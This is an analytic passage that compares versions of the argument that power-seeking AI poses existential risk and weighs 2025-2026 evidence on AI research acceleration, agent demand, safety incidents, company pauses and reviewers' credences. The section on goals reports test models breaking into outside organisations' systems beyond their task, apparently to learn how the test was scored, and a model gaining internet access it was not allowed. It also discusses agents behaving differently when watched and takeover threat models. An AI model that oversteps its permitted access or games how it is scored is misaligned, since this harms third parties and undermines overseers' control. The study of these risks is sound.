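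A more ordinary objection is that developers will mostly succeed in giving machines harmless goals. This doesn't challenge orthogonality, but it makes three premises less likely to be true: Carlsmith's premise 3, Grace's premise 2, and premise 2 in Cappelen and colleagues.

Even versions of the argument that are all stated in terms of likelihood may use "misaligned" in different senses. According to Thorstad, Richard Ngo and Adam Bales use the word for goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, whereas Carlsmith uses it for behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. A system might have the goal of running the world but never act on it, because its developers keep it in circumstances where trying would be pointless. Ngo and Bales would call its goal misaligned, and its inaction would count against a later step about seeking power. For Carlsmith, the same system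 is practically PS-aligned, so the fact that developers can easily build it counts against premise 3.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's summary depends on instrumental convergence as a premise, because nothing else in it gives a superintelligence a reason to take what humans need. The corresponding premise in Carlsmith's argument is that some deployed systems will seek power, and instrumental convergence is his main reason for believing it. If instrumental convergence turned out to be false, he could still look for another reason to believe that premise.

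Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give AI systems the goal of seeking power. This possibility could support a general premise that AI systems will seek power, but not Carlsmith's, because he counts only power-seeking that the designers did not intend.

Instrumental convergence also supports more than one of the six premises, so a reader who doubts it can mistakenly count that doubt twice. Thorstad explains that people defend Power-Seeking by arguing that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and defend Alignment Difficulty by arguing that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. Suppose a reader starts with Carlsmith's credences and decides that doubting instrumental convergence should halve the risk. Halving the credence in either premise 3 (from 40 to 20 percent) or premise 4 lowers the total from about 5.1 percent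 to 2.6 percent. If the reader forgets the first adjustment and halves both, the total falls to 1.3 percent.

The doubt is harder to place on the shorter lists of premises. Someone who thinks that machines with odd goals would leave people alone can accept both of Müller and Cannon's premises, but then has to object that the conclusion doesn't follow. Cappelen and colleagues treat the same thought as a version of the alignment story, which counts against premise 2. In the third premise, Grace moves from bad goals to a bad future on the grounds that the systems will be able to take control. Someone who thinks they would be able to but wouldn't try has to reject that premise, even though it emphasises ability.

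Thorstad also collects later statements of the thesis. Bales and colleagues say that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals, Dung says much the same, and Ngo and Bales say that such subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. All three describe what would be useful to an agent, whereas Bostrom's original sentence also infers what agents will pursue. The later wordings are easier to defend, but an argument that uses them needs a separate step from what is useful to what agents will pursue.

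### Steps that only some versions state

Deployment is easy to overlook because some versions assume it without listing it as a premise. Grace's basic case begins with "if people build superhuman AI systems", and Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" sets aside the possibility that people decide not to. Someone who thinks companies will refuse to release a machine until they know it is safe has no premise to reject on either list. On Carlsmith's list, the same person can assign a lower probability to premise 3, because an unproven system would not be attractive to deploy, or to premise 4, because few such systems would be released.

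Carlsmith also restates his argument in an appendix with fewer premises, leaving out the one about strong incentives. He accounts for part of that premise's uncertainty in the premise about alignment, lowering its probability from 40 to 35 percent. He explains that without strong incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to be attractive enough to deploy.

The change is small, but one can work out what it implies. Let x be the probability of the alignment premise if there are no strong incentives. His 80 percent for incentives then gives:

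0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × x = 0.35, so x = 0.15.

By these figures, Carlsmith would give the alignment premise only 15 percent in a world where nobody particularly wanted APS systems. Readers of the shorter list might take its 35 percent as a judgement about engineering difficulty alone, but it partly reflects what people will want to buy. Carlsmith also says he would find it very reassuring if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful, but the shorter list has no separate premise for this possibility.

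The reconstructions also differ in how they treat correction. Müller and Cannon's first premise is simply that superintelligent AI would be out of human control. Danaher's discussion showed that Bostrom's summary has no premise that rules out catching a dangerous machine during testing. Carlsmith, by contrast, asks about correction both before and after the first trillion dollars of damage.

The hope that a terrible accident will frighten the world into stopping AI development counts against different premises on the two lists. For Carlsmith, if the accident costs more than a trillion dollars, it counts against premise 5, the second-last, because premise 4 has already come true. For Cappelen and colleagues, it belongs to the cultural plateau story and counts against premise 1, because a successful ban would stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. The difference comes from the meaning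 of "powerful" on each list. Carlsmith's systems can cause an enormous accident and still be too weak to threaten humanity's survival.

Carlsmith also imagines an outcome that fits neither success nor correction. People might be unable to remove a misaligned system, perhaps because it has made too many copies of itself, or unwilling to do what removal requires, which could mean shutting down the internet. They might then reach a compromise with the system and keep some of their power. He thinks things would already be dire by then, and doubts the compromise would last if the system had long-term goals and continuing opportunities to gain more power. Someone who thinks it would last should assign premise 5 a lower probability. That person could also reject premise 2 on Cappelen and colleagues' list, provided people could still make meaningful choices.

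Only Carlsmith, and Thorstad following him, treat the claim that losing control would be a catastrophe as a separate premise. Thorstad lists several ways philosophers might deny it. Some hold that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better, so an empty future would not be a great loss. Others worry that our descendants might suffer, or suggest that whatever replaces us might be wiser and more numerous.

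Bostrom's summary ends with human extinction, so someone who accepts one of these views can agree with all of it and not mind the outcome. Cappelen and colleagues address this in their definition of destruction. Müller and Cannon also address it by definition, saying that an ethical superintelligence would not be an existential risk unless the most ethical course was to end the human species, in which case they think we should probably not call it a risk.

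Grace combines this question with the one about goals, because her second premise is that the systems will want outcomes about as bad as an empty universe. A reader might give that premise a low probability because they expect training to go well, or because they think even strange machines would create something worthwhile. Her list doesn't distinguish between these readers, although they would disagree about whether to fund alignment research.

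### Whether another reader would agree

Filling in the table takes judgement, and a second reader might mark some cells differently. Even Müller and Cannon word their own first premise in three different ways. In the published argument, the premise is that superintelligent AI is "a realistic prospect". In the abstract, they write that AI "may reach superintelligent levels", and in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post that invited comments on the paper, they call superintelligence only "possible". Someone who expects superintelligence in ten thousand years could agree that it is possible but deny that it is a realistic prospect.

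The post also says that a superintelligence might have an "instrumental or final" goal that is at odds with human existence. Getting resources would be an instrumental goal, so a reader working from the post might say that Müller and Cannon take power-seeking for granted, and change that cell from "absent" to "background assumption".

Comparing the premises extracted by several readers or machines reduces reliance on a single reader. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract premises from what people said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. They covered nearly all of its first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

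The models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. DeepSeek and Claude then separately listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, sorting the premises into five types: claims about past or present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions, and judgements of what is good or bad. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two lists with the summary and produced a final version. The models also had to add premises that a guest needed but had not stated, assuming that the guest meant to be coherent.

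This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, usually with four to seven premises each. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated more than 90 percent of their factual claims and forecasts, but left about 40 percent of their definitions and evaluations unstated. The table above shows a similar pattern, since three of the six versions that reach catastrophe treat its badness as a background assumption.

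To find out where people disagree, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models classified 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. For each contradiction, the researchers looked for premises that could not both be true and asked which of these conflicts were roots, meaning that they would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

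| Type of premise | Share of root conflicts | Share expected from the premises used |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The remaining 4 percent or so were about definitions. The right-hand column shows how the conflicts would have divided if every premise had been equally likely to cause one. Compared with that baseline, people argued about forecasts more than twice as often and about facts half as often.

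For example, they compare two computer scientists: Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven conflicts between them and classified three as roots: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether the history of inventing countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four conflicts depended on the first root. In the first table's terms, all three roots concern whether people can correct dangerous systems in time.

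But LeCun also said that social species have a built-in desire to dominate and that people have no significant incentive to give it to machines. This isn't among the seven conflicts because the models counted only incompatible claims about the same point, and Yampolskiy's argument contained no claim about whether AI systems will seek power. This method will tend to miss premises that one version has and another lacks, which matter most when comparing lists of different lengths.

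Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme also doesn't separate disagreement about whether a claim is true from disagreement about whether the evidence justifies believing it. Thorstad mostly argues that defenders have not supported Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which the scheme would have to treat as a disagreement about values.

### How well the extraction held up

To check the method, two doctoral students read summaries of thirty guests and wrote out the arguments themselves, then looked at what the models had produced from the same summaries. In the first round, using output from November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and they said the models had missed some arguments. After Koçak and colleagues revised the system, the students fully accepted 196 of 200 chains in the June 2026 output. They found nothing that the models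 had made up.

The same thirty summaries therefore gave 109 chains in one round and 200 in the next. Some of the increase probably came from arguments the earlier version had missed. But the students had also been fully satisfied with about 90 percent of the first set, so their approval doesn't show that there is only one right way to divide what a speaker said. One student remarked that claims they had listed as conclusions often appeared in the models' version as premises for larger conclusions, and that human readers would disagree about such cases too. The first table is also meant to record whether a claim is a premise or something else.

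The check has other limits. Models wrote the summaries, so the students could not have noticed if a summary had distorted the interview. The students also judged finished chains, and accepting a reconstruction is easier than producing the same one independently. The figures measure how often the students accepted the models' work, not how often their own reconstructions matched.

The closest thing to such a measure is the agreement between DeepSeek and Claude. For existential risk, 74 percent of the conflicts in the final list were found by both models, but only 60 percent were placed by both at exactly the same point in the two arguments. So when both found a conflict, they disagreed about its exact location roughly one time in five. Koçak and colleagues attribute this gap to where in a chain each model anchors a conflict. People who agree that an argument has a problem may likewise blame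 different premises for it.

Koçak and colleagues analysed none of the seven texts in the first table, so their agreement figures can't be applied to it. Premises should be harder to identify in interviews, which are looser than numbered arguments. But Koçak and colleagues compared people with opposite conclusions, while most of the authors in the table argue for the same conclusion and differ more subtly. Koçak and colleagues also matched the arguments on each side to common questions by hand, a step much like choosing the rows of a table.

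A direct test would be simple to run. Several people could read the seven texts and fill in the 49 cells separately. Simple percentages would flatter them, because "premise" is by far the most common entry, and two people who guessed would often both write it. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect by chance:

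kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the table above, 29 cells are premises, 13 are background assumptions, 6 are absent and 1 is a supporting reason. If a second reader used the labels in the same proportions, the two readers would agree on about 44 percent of the cells by chance. If they agreed on 40 of the 49 cells, or 82 percent, kappa would be about 0.67.

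The effect on the comparison would depend on which nine cells they disagreed about. If the second reader had mostly marked background assumptions as absent, the comparison would change very little, because the author leaves those assumptions unstated in either case. If the second reader thought Bostrom's "could" was too weak to count as a premise about success, the six versions would no longer all share that premise.

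## Evidence on the premises where the versions part

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on four of the disputed points: whether AI speeds up its own development, whether people want to build capable agents, what goals those agents pursue, and whether people respond to warnings. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and both companies are largely reporting on themselves.

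### AI that speeds up AI research

Chalmers's third premise and, less directly, Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage depend on AI speeding up its own development. Carlsmith's argument doesn't.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. They conclude that it would only if the research help from better AI outweighed the growing difficulty of the research. This condition is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but it uses quantities that companies could measure.

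If algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability by the same factor, models gain about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that keeping up the pace would also take 2.7 times as much research effort. For the more capable models to supply all of that increase, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

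The gain so far looks smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though they expect the gain per point to be rising.

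This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which 9 percent would exceed. But if Claude only doubles engineers' productivity, the gain is about 4 percent per point, below even the lower threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold.

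The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they thought the true multiple could be between 1.3 and 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

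Anthropic's published estimates were lower. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and one of 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 times using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

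A twofold speed-up doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself. Anthropic was still adding computing power, though no faster than before, while the economists' condition is about what would happen if computing power stopped growing, so both findings can be true. The findings are not entirely independent, since Cunningham works at METR. METR's staff also warn that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. They saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but they have little confidence in this. Even a year of faster progress would be little evidence about the much longer growth that Thorstad doubts.

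Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces the R&D Automation Index, which instead measures how far Claude has automated the company's AI research and development. By the company's own count, Claude "leads" 26 percent of this work, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, but does not work fully autonomously in any of the measured areas.

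The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Assuming that shares of work match shares of time, if Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work overall would get done only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from help with work that people still lead, which fits what employees told METR.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are much higher. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15 percent a point, productivity doubles over five points on the index, so a real doubling over fewer points would pass the economists'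 threshold. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's speed does not imply an equal gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

Evaluators and developers also disagree about how close the danger is. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

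Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says the details are commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but some of what Cunningham and colleagues request would reveal less than instructions for doing the research. They want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies and how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would show whether a shortage of one cancels the benefit of the other.

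Even these measurements wouldn't settle all of Bostrom's case. The economists think AI progress could accelerate on narrow tasks such as programming, where a machine can check its own answers, without accelerating as much in areas like judgement or vision. Chalmers considered the same possibility when he listed obstacles that would make an intelligence explosion uninteresting. And faster progress gives one project a decisive lead only if its rivals don't speed up too.

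### Capable agents and the demand for them

Carlsmith's first two premises and Grace's first step require systems that plan, and Carlsmith also requires strong incentives to build them. METR measures one part of the ability to plan, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need.

In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks lasting 4 hours and 49 minutes half the time, but could reach an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 27-minute figure may be less reassuring than it looks to someone worried about AI carrying out long plans. If every 27 minutes of work brought an independent 20 percent chance of failure, the model would complete only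 about one in eleven tasks of nearly five hours, rather than about half. Either it recovers from many of its mistakes, or its success depends more on the kind of task than on the length.

The Decoder criticises the small sample behind the 2025 figure, and METR itself attributed the upper end of the range, more than 20 hours, to noise. By 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports was at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. Longer tasks would help, but people would still have to set and mark them, so they would test a system's competence without testing whether it understands its own position or pursues goals nobody gave it.

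Demand for agents is easier to see. Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. It also found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its own coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, Anthropic found. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said that internal coding agents' share of its research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months.

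These are companies' figures about products they sell, and most concern programming. The economists cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Anthropic found in its January 2026 economic report that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, which gives customers a reason to keep checking its work.

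The figures are strong evidence that people want software that can plan for hours. This supports much of Carlsmith's second premise, but he also requires strategic awareness, which customers may not want for its own sake. Grace's rule-following robot is still a possible product, and the figures don't show that buyers would prefer a maximiser. A better test would be what companies buy when they can choose between one agent with a broad objective and several narrow systems that do the same job. If they accept worse results or higher costs to keep the narrow systems, the incentive is weaker than sales of agents suggest.

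### What the incidents show about goals

All the versions that conclude in catastrophe need a premise about harmful goals. The older evidence for unintended goals came largely from small experiments, such as one in which an agent meant to water tomatoes could instead put a bucket over its head so that it saw no dry ones. In 2026, some failures had real-world effects.

In July, several models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity abilities went beyond the test and entered other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says a highly capable internal research model was mainly responsible. In September, another research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100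 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In its investigation of the July incident, published in August, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. If so, they wanted access as a means to that end. This is what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, and it is good evidence that capable agents will sometimes go after useful things without permission. It is not an example of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because the models did not try to gain lasting control over people, according to OpenAI's account, and learning how a test is scored does not require such control.

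The lack of a takeover attempt is only weak evidence that such systems would refuse to make one, because none of them had a realistic chance of succeeding. An agent willing to disempower humanity could have behaved exactly like an unwilling one in July.

Thorstad argued more hopefully that current models understand moral reasons, as GPT-4o did when it declined to give anyone cancer. The models in the July incident could presumably have explained why people shouldn't break into a company's computers, but if so, that understanding didn't stop them.

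But the incident is hard to interpret, because the models were running with reduced safeguards in an exercise about hacking and may have mistaken the outside systems they broke into for part of it. The incident is evidence against Thorstad only if the models recognised that those systems were outside the exercise and broke into them anyway.

Developers' assessments are much less alarming. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and found no new concerning alignment properties. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, which covers different models under unusual conditions. A risk rating also depends on more than a model's goals, because it takes into account what the model can do and how closely people supervise it. A system could therefore be rated low-risk even if Carlsmith would call it only practically aligned.

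Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in everyday use in August. Its monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. Many of these may have been harmless mistakes, so the figure is not a count of attempts to gain power. The low rate suggests that the typical decision is safe, which is some evidence against the claim that a wide range of agents will behave dangerously. It is weaker evidence against Carlsmith's argument, in which a few dangerous systems may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

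Researchers could get better evidence by giving agents an ordinary task and several chances to gain money or access that would help with it. They could vary how easy each chance was to take, how much harm it would do, and whether the agent had reason to think anyone was watching. If agents turned down easy gains whenever people would get hurt, even when they had no reason to think they were watched, that would support Thorstad's view, but if they did so only when they thought they were watched, it would support Bostrom's worry about the treacherous turn. Researchers would still have to argue from small harms to the disempowerment of humanity, since they can't safely give an agent the chance to cause the latter.

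### Whether warnings bring a response

Carlsmith's doubts about his fourth premise rest mainly on warning shots, while Cappelen and colleagues' cultural plateau requires a lasting ban. The 2026 incidents were small warnings by either standard. Experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July hack cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

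OpenAI responded in August by announcing a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for deployment. The company cited the July incident, rapid internal progress, and early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports, and many other Astra workloads had to wait for more secure environments. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

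The September incident led OpenAI to stop training its most capable models again. It barred internet access, had teams of agents search its defences for weaknesses, and repaired the ones they found. It resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

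Someone who doubts that warning shots lead to caution might have predicted a weaker response from OpenAI. It paused twice over incidents that cost far less than a hurricane, and it accepted delays and an estimated 20 percent increase in the computing needed to run the models it monitors. It has also promised to slow or stop work on any system it can't sufficiently safeguard.

But the second failure came only about a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, and the two pauses lasted 25 days in total. A company working at twice its old pace, as METR thinks Anthropic is, could lose 25 days and be back on its old schedule 25 days later. The pauses served their purpose of giving OpenAI time to make repairs, but they can't have slowed AI progress much.

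The industry's wider response has so far been mostly talk. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but the head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. METR was inside Anthropic at the time and found the company moving about twice as fast as a year before. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also contrasts this acceleration with the calls to slow down. The acceleration fits the race among developers that Cappelen and colleagues describe, though it is not necessarily hypocrisy, because Amodei wanted the whole industry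 to slow down together.

Companies can also respond by withholding a model from the public, but a withheld model can still act outside its limits or help build its successor. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was never on sale, and the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are also unreleased. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about deployed systems, and he added only a percentage point or two for other routes. If companies rely heavily on unreleased models, either that allowance is too small or "deployed" has to include use inside the company.

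None of this evidence tests Carlsmith's fifth premise, which concerns what people would do after enormous damage. For smaller warnings, a fall in reported incidents would be ambiguous, for the reason Carlsmith gives, so independent reviewers would need to verify repairs and search old records for failures that went unnoticed. A company will face a harder test if it has to choose between staying paused and keeping its lead over a rival that has not stopped.

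## How reviewers and forecasters scored Carlsmith's six premises

People who use different versions of the argument may seem to disagree about AI when they have only divided the argument into different premises. Carlsmith's list makes estimates easier to compare, because more than thirty people have assigned probabilities to the same six premises.

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked a group of researchers to read his 2021 draft and fill in a questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Open Philanthropy warned them that the claims were "imprecisely operationalized" and asked only for rough probabilities, which it found more useful than words like "plausible". Twelve reviewers agreed to make their answers public, and a thirteenth, an economist, declined.

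The philosophers among the reviewers were Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad, Ben Levinstein and David Wallace. Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares worked on AI risk or forecasting, while Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less familiar with the debate. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

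The table runs from the lowest overall estimate to the highest. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true. Bold marks each reviewer's lowest credence.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | **0.1%** | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
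| Computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | none | over 80% | far below 1% | **far below 0.1%** | under 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | **15%** | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | **20%** | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | **10%** | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | **10%** | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | **40%** | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
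| Nanda | 65% | **50%** | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | **50%** | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | **65%** | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | **75%** | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | **85%** | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% |

Wallace gave no figure for catastrophe, and his overall 2 percent fits his other figures only if he treated that premise as certain. The computer scientist may have meant 0.99 percent rather than 99 percent for timelines, and may have misread the final premise. Soares first scored a three-premise version of the argument at 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent, the figure listed for him. He chose the six figures in his row off the cuff in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

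Reviewers and forecasters scored the same six premises but disagreed about which was least likely, and each premise received the lowest score from at least one of them. If the computer scientist misread the last premise, about catastrophe, this is true only of the other five. A reviewer's lowest score is also not always low. Lifland's is 65 percent, which is higher than four of Thorstad's six scores.

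The reviewers disagree much more about some premises than others. Excluding Thorstad and the computer scientist, whose figures would dominate the comparison, the highest score is 9.5 times the lowest for high-impact failures, 9 times for timelines, 6 times for alignment difficulty, and just under 5 times for disempowerment. For incentives and for catastrophe, the highest score is only twice the lowest, so a disagreement about just one of those two premises could at most double or halve the overall estimate.

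### Timelines and incentives

Soares thought that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go, and summed up his position as "wanna bet?" He recalled that sceptics used to name particular tasks that machines could not do, such as recognising images or playing Go. He said that machines had since done nearly all of them and that the remaining objections were vague.

Carlsmith answered that a field can make impressive progress for fifty years and still be less than halfway to its goal, as may be true of brain emulation. He also doubted that people understood AI well enough to recognise the remaining obstacles. This is a fair reply to an argument from past progress, but the agents people use in 2026 fit Soares's estimate of 85 percent better than Wallace's 10 percent.

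Wallace suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system. If so, anyone who can build one will also know a good deal about its goals, which would make alignment easier and delay the arrival of APS systems. He also doubted that developers would use anything as crude as training data to teach an AI its goals. The unintended behaviour of some agents in 2026 is evidence against the connection he suspected, at least for current systems.

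Nanda gave incentives his lowest score, but his main objections were about other things. He wanted more discussion of timelines and a separate premise about warning shots. He also thought Carlsmith described deployment too much as a rational weighing of pros and cons and said too little about bias. A reviewer's lowest credence therefore doesn't always match their main objection. Thorstad's 20 percent for incentives is easier to explain, since he asked Carlsmith to specify more precisely what kind of planning and how much strategic awareness the argument requires.

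### Alignment difficulty

Thorstad's overall estimate is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and the largest single reason is his 0.1 percent for alignment difficulty. If he adopted Carlsmith's 40 percent for that premise and kept his other scores, his overall estimate would still be below 0.01 percent. Adopting Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment as well would raise it to 0.7 percent.

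Thorstad's written reason for the low score is that Carlsmith offers too little positive argument for instrumental convergence, a complaint Thorstad develops in his 2026 paper. A weak argument for a premise doesn't by itself justify a credence of 0.1 percent, which also needs evidence from similar cases. Thorstad can point out that hardly any people try to take over the world. But Carlsmith's third premise also covers much smaller kinds of unintended power-seeking, and the break-ins of July 2026 may be a mild case. Although they don't show how hard such behaviour would be to prevent, they make 0.1 percent difficult to defend now.

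In a discussion of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, one commenter responded to the figure by telling the reviewers to practise calibration. Another replied that extremely low credences are fine in principle, because anyone who spreads belief over millions of possibilities has to give most of them almost nothing. That reasoning applies to lottery tickets, but the question of whether aligned systems will be much harder to build has only two possible answers, so a very low credence in one needs strong evidence for the other.

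Garfinkel, who gave the premise 15 percent, raised a different objection, that people rarely do engineering or science alone. Thousands of people with different skills built and extended the International Space Station, using a great deal of software. Many separate AI systems might likewise do such work if it were automated, and perhaps none of them would plan or seek power by itself. Any danger would then come largely from how people had connected the systems. Institutions would be a better comparison for such a network than human evolution, and keeping people involved at key points would be a more promising safeguard.

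Carlsmith thought this was an important point. He said that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who predicted its behaviour by imagining a very large human would often be wrong. He added that developers will have to train the basic mental skills they can't write by hand, so much of the thinking may still happen inside the separate parts, where training can go wrong. Garfinkel also thought it plausible that developers could easily select for systems that don't seek power.

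Soares thinks his 90 percent requires only that alignment be too hard to finish between the day one team has a sufficiently capable system and the day somebody deploys one. He compares the hope that alignment will be easy to a programmer's hope that new code will have no bugs. He also thinks people might use a system that doesn't look very safe. For example, a team might deploy one it distrusts because a foreign government already has a copy and is about to do something more reckless with it.

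Carlsmith expects developers to have years of experience with systems similar enough to learn from, and to give those systems influence gradually, withdrawing it when something goes wrong. He also allows some chance that systems will simply do what people train them to do. OpenAI's pauses and repairs in 2026 resemble the process he describes. He and Soares disagree about whether lessons from these systems will carry over to much stronger ones.

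### Damage, correction and loss of control

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. His main disagreements concern what would happen after the first trillion dollars of damage. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argues that a dangerous system would be kept in check by other powerful agents, including other AI systems. He offers China as an example of a misaligned agent that other countries restrain, even though it has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He adds that people could control a rogue system's supply of computing power by using the US Navy to stop chip shipments or missiles to destroy the data centres.

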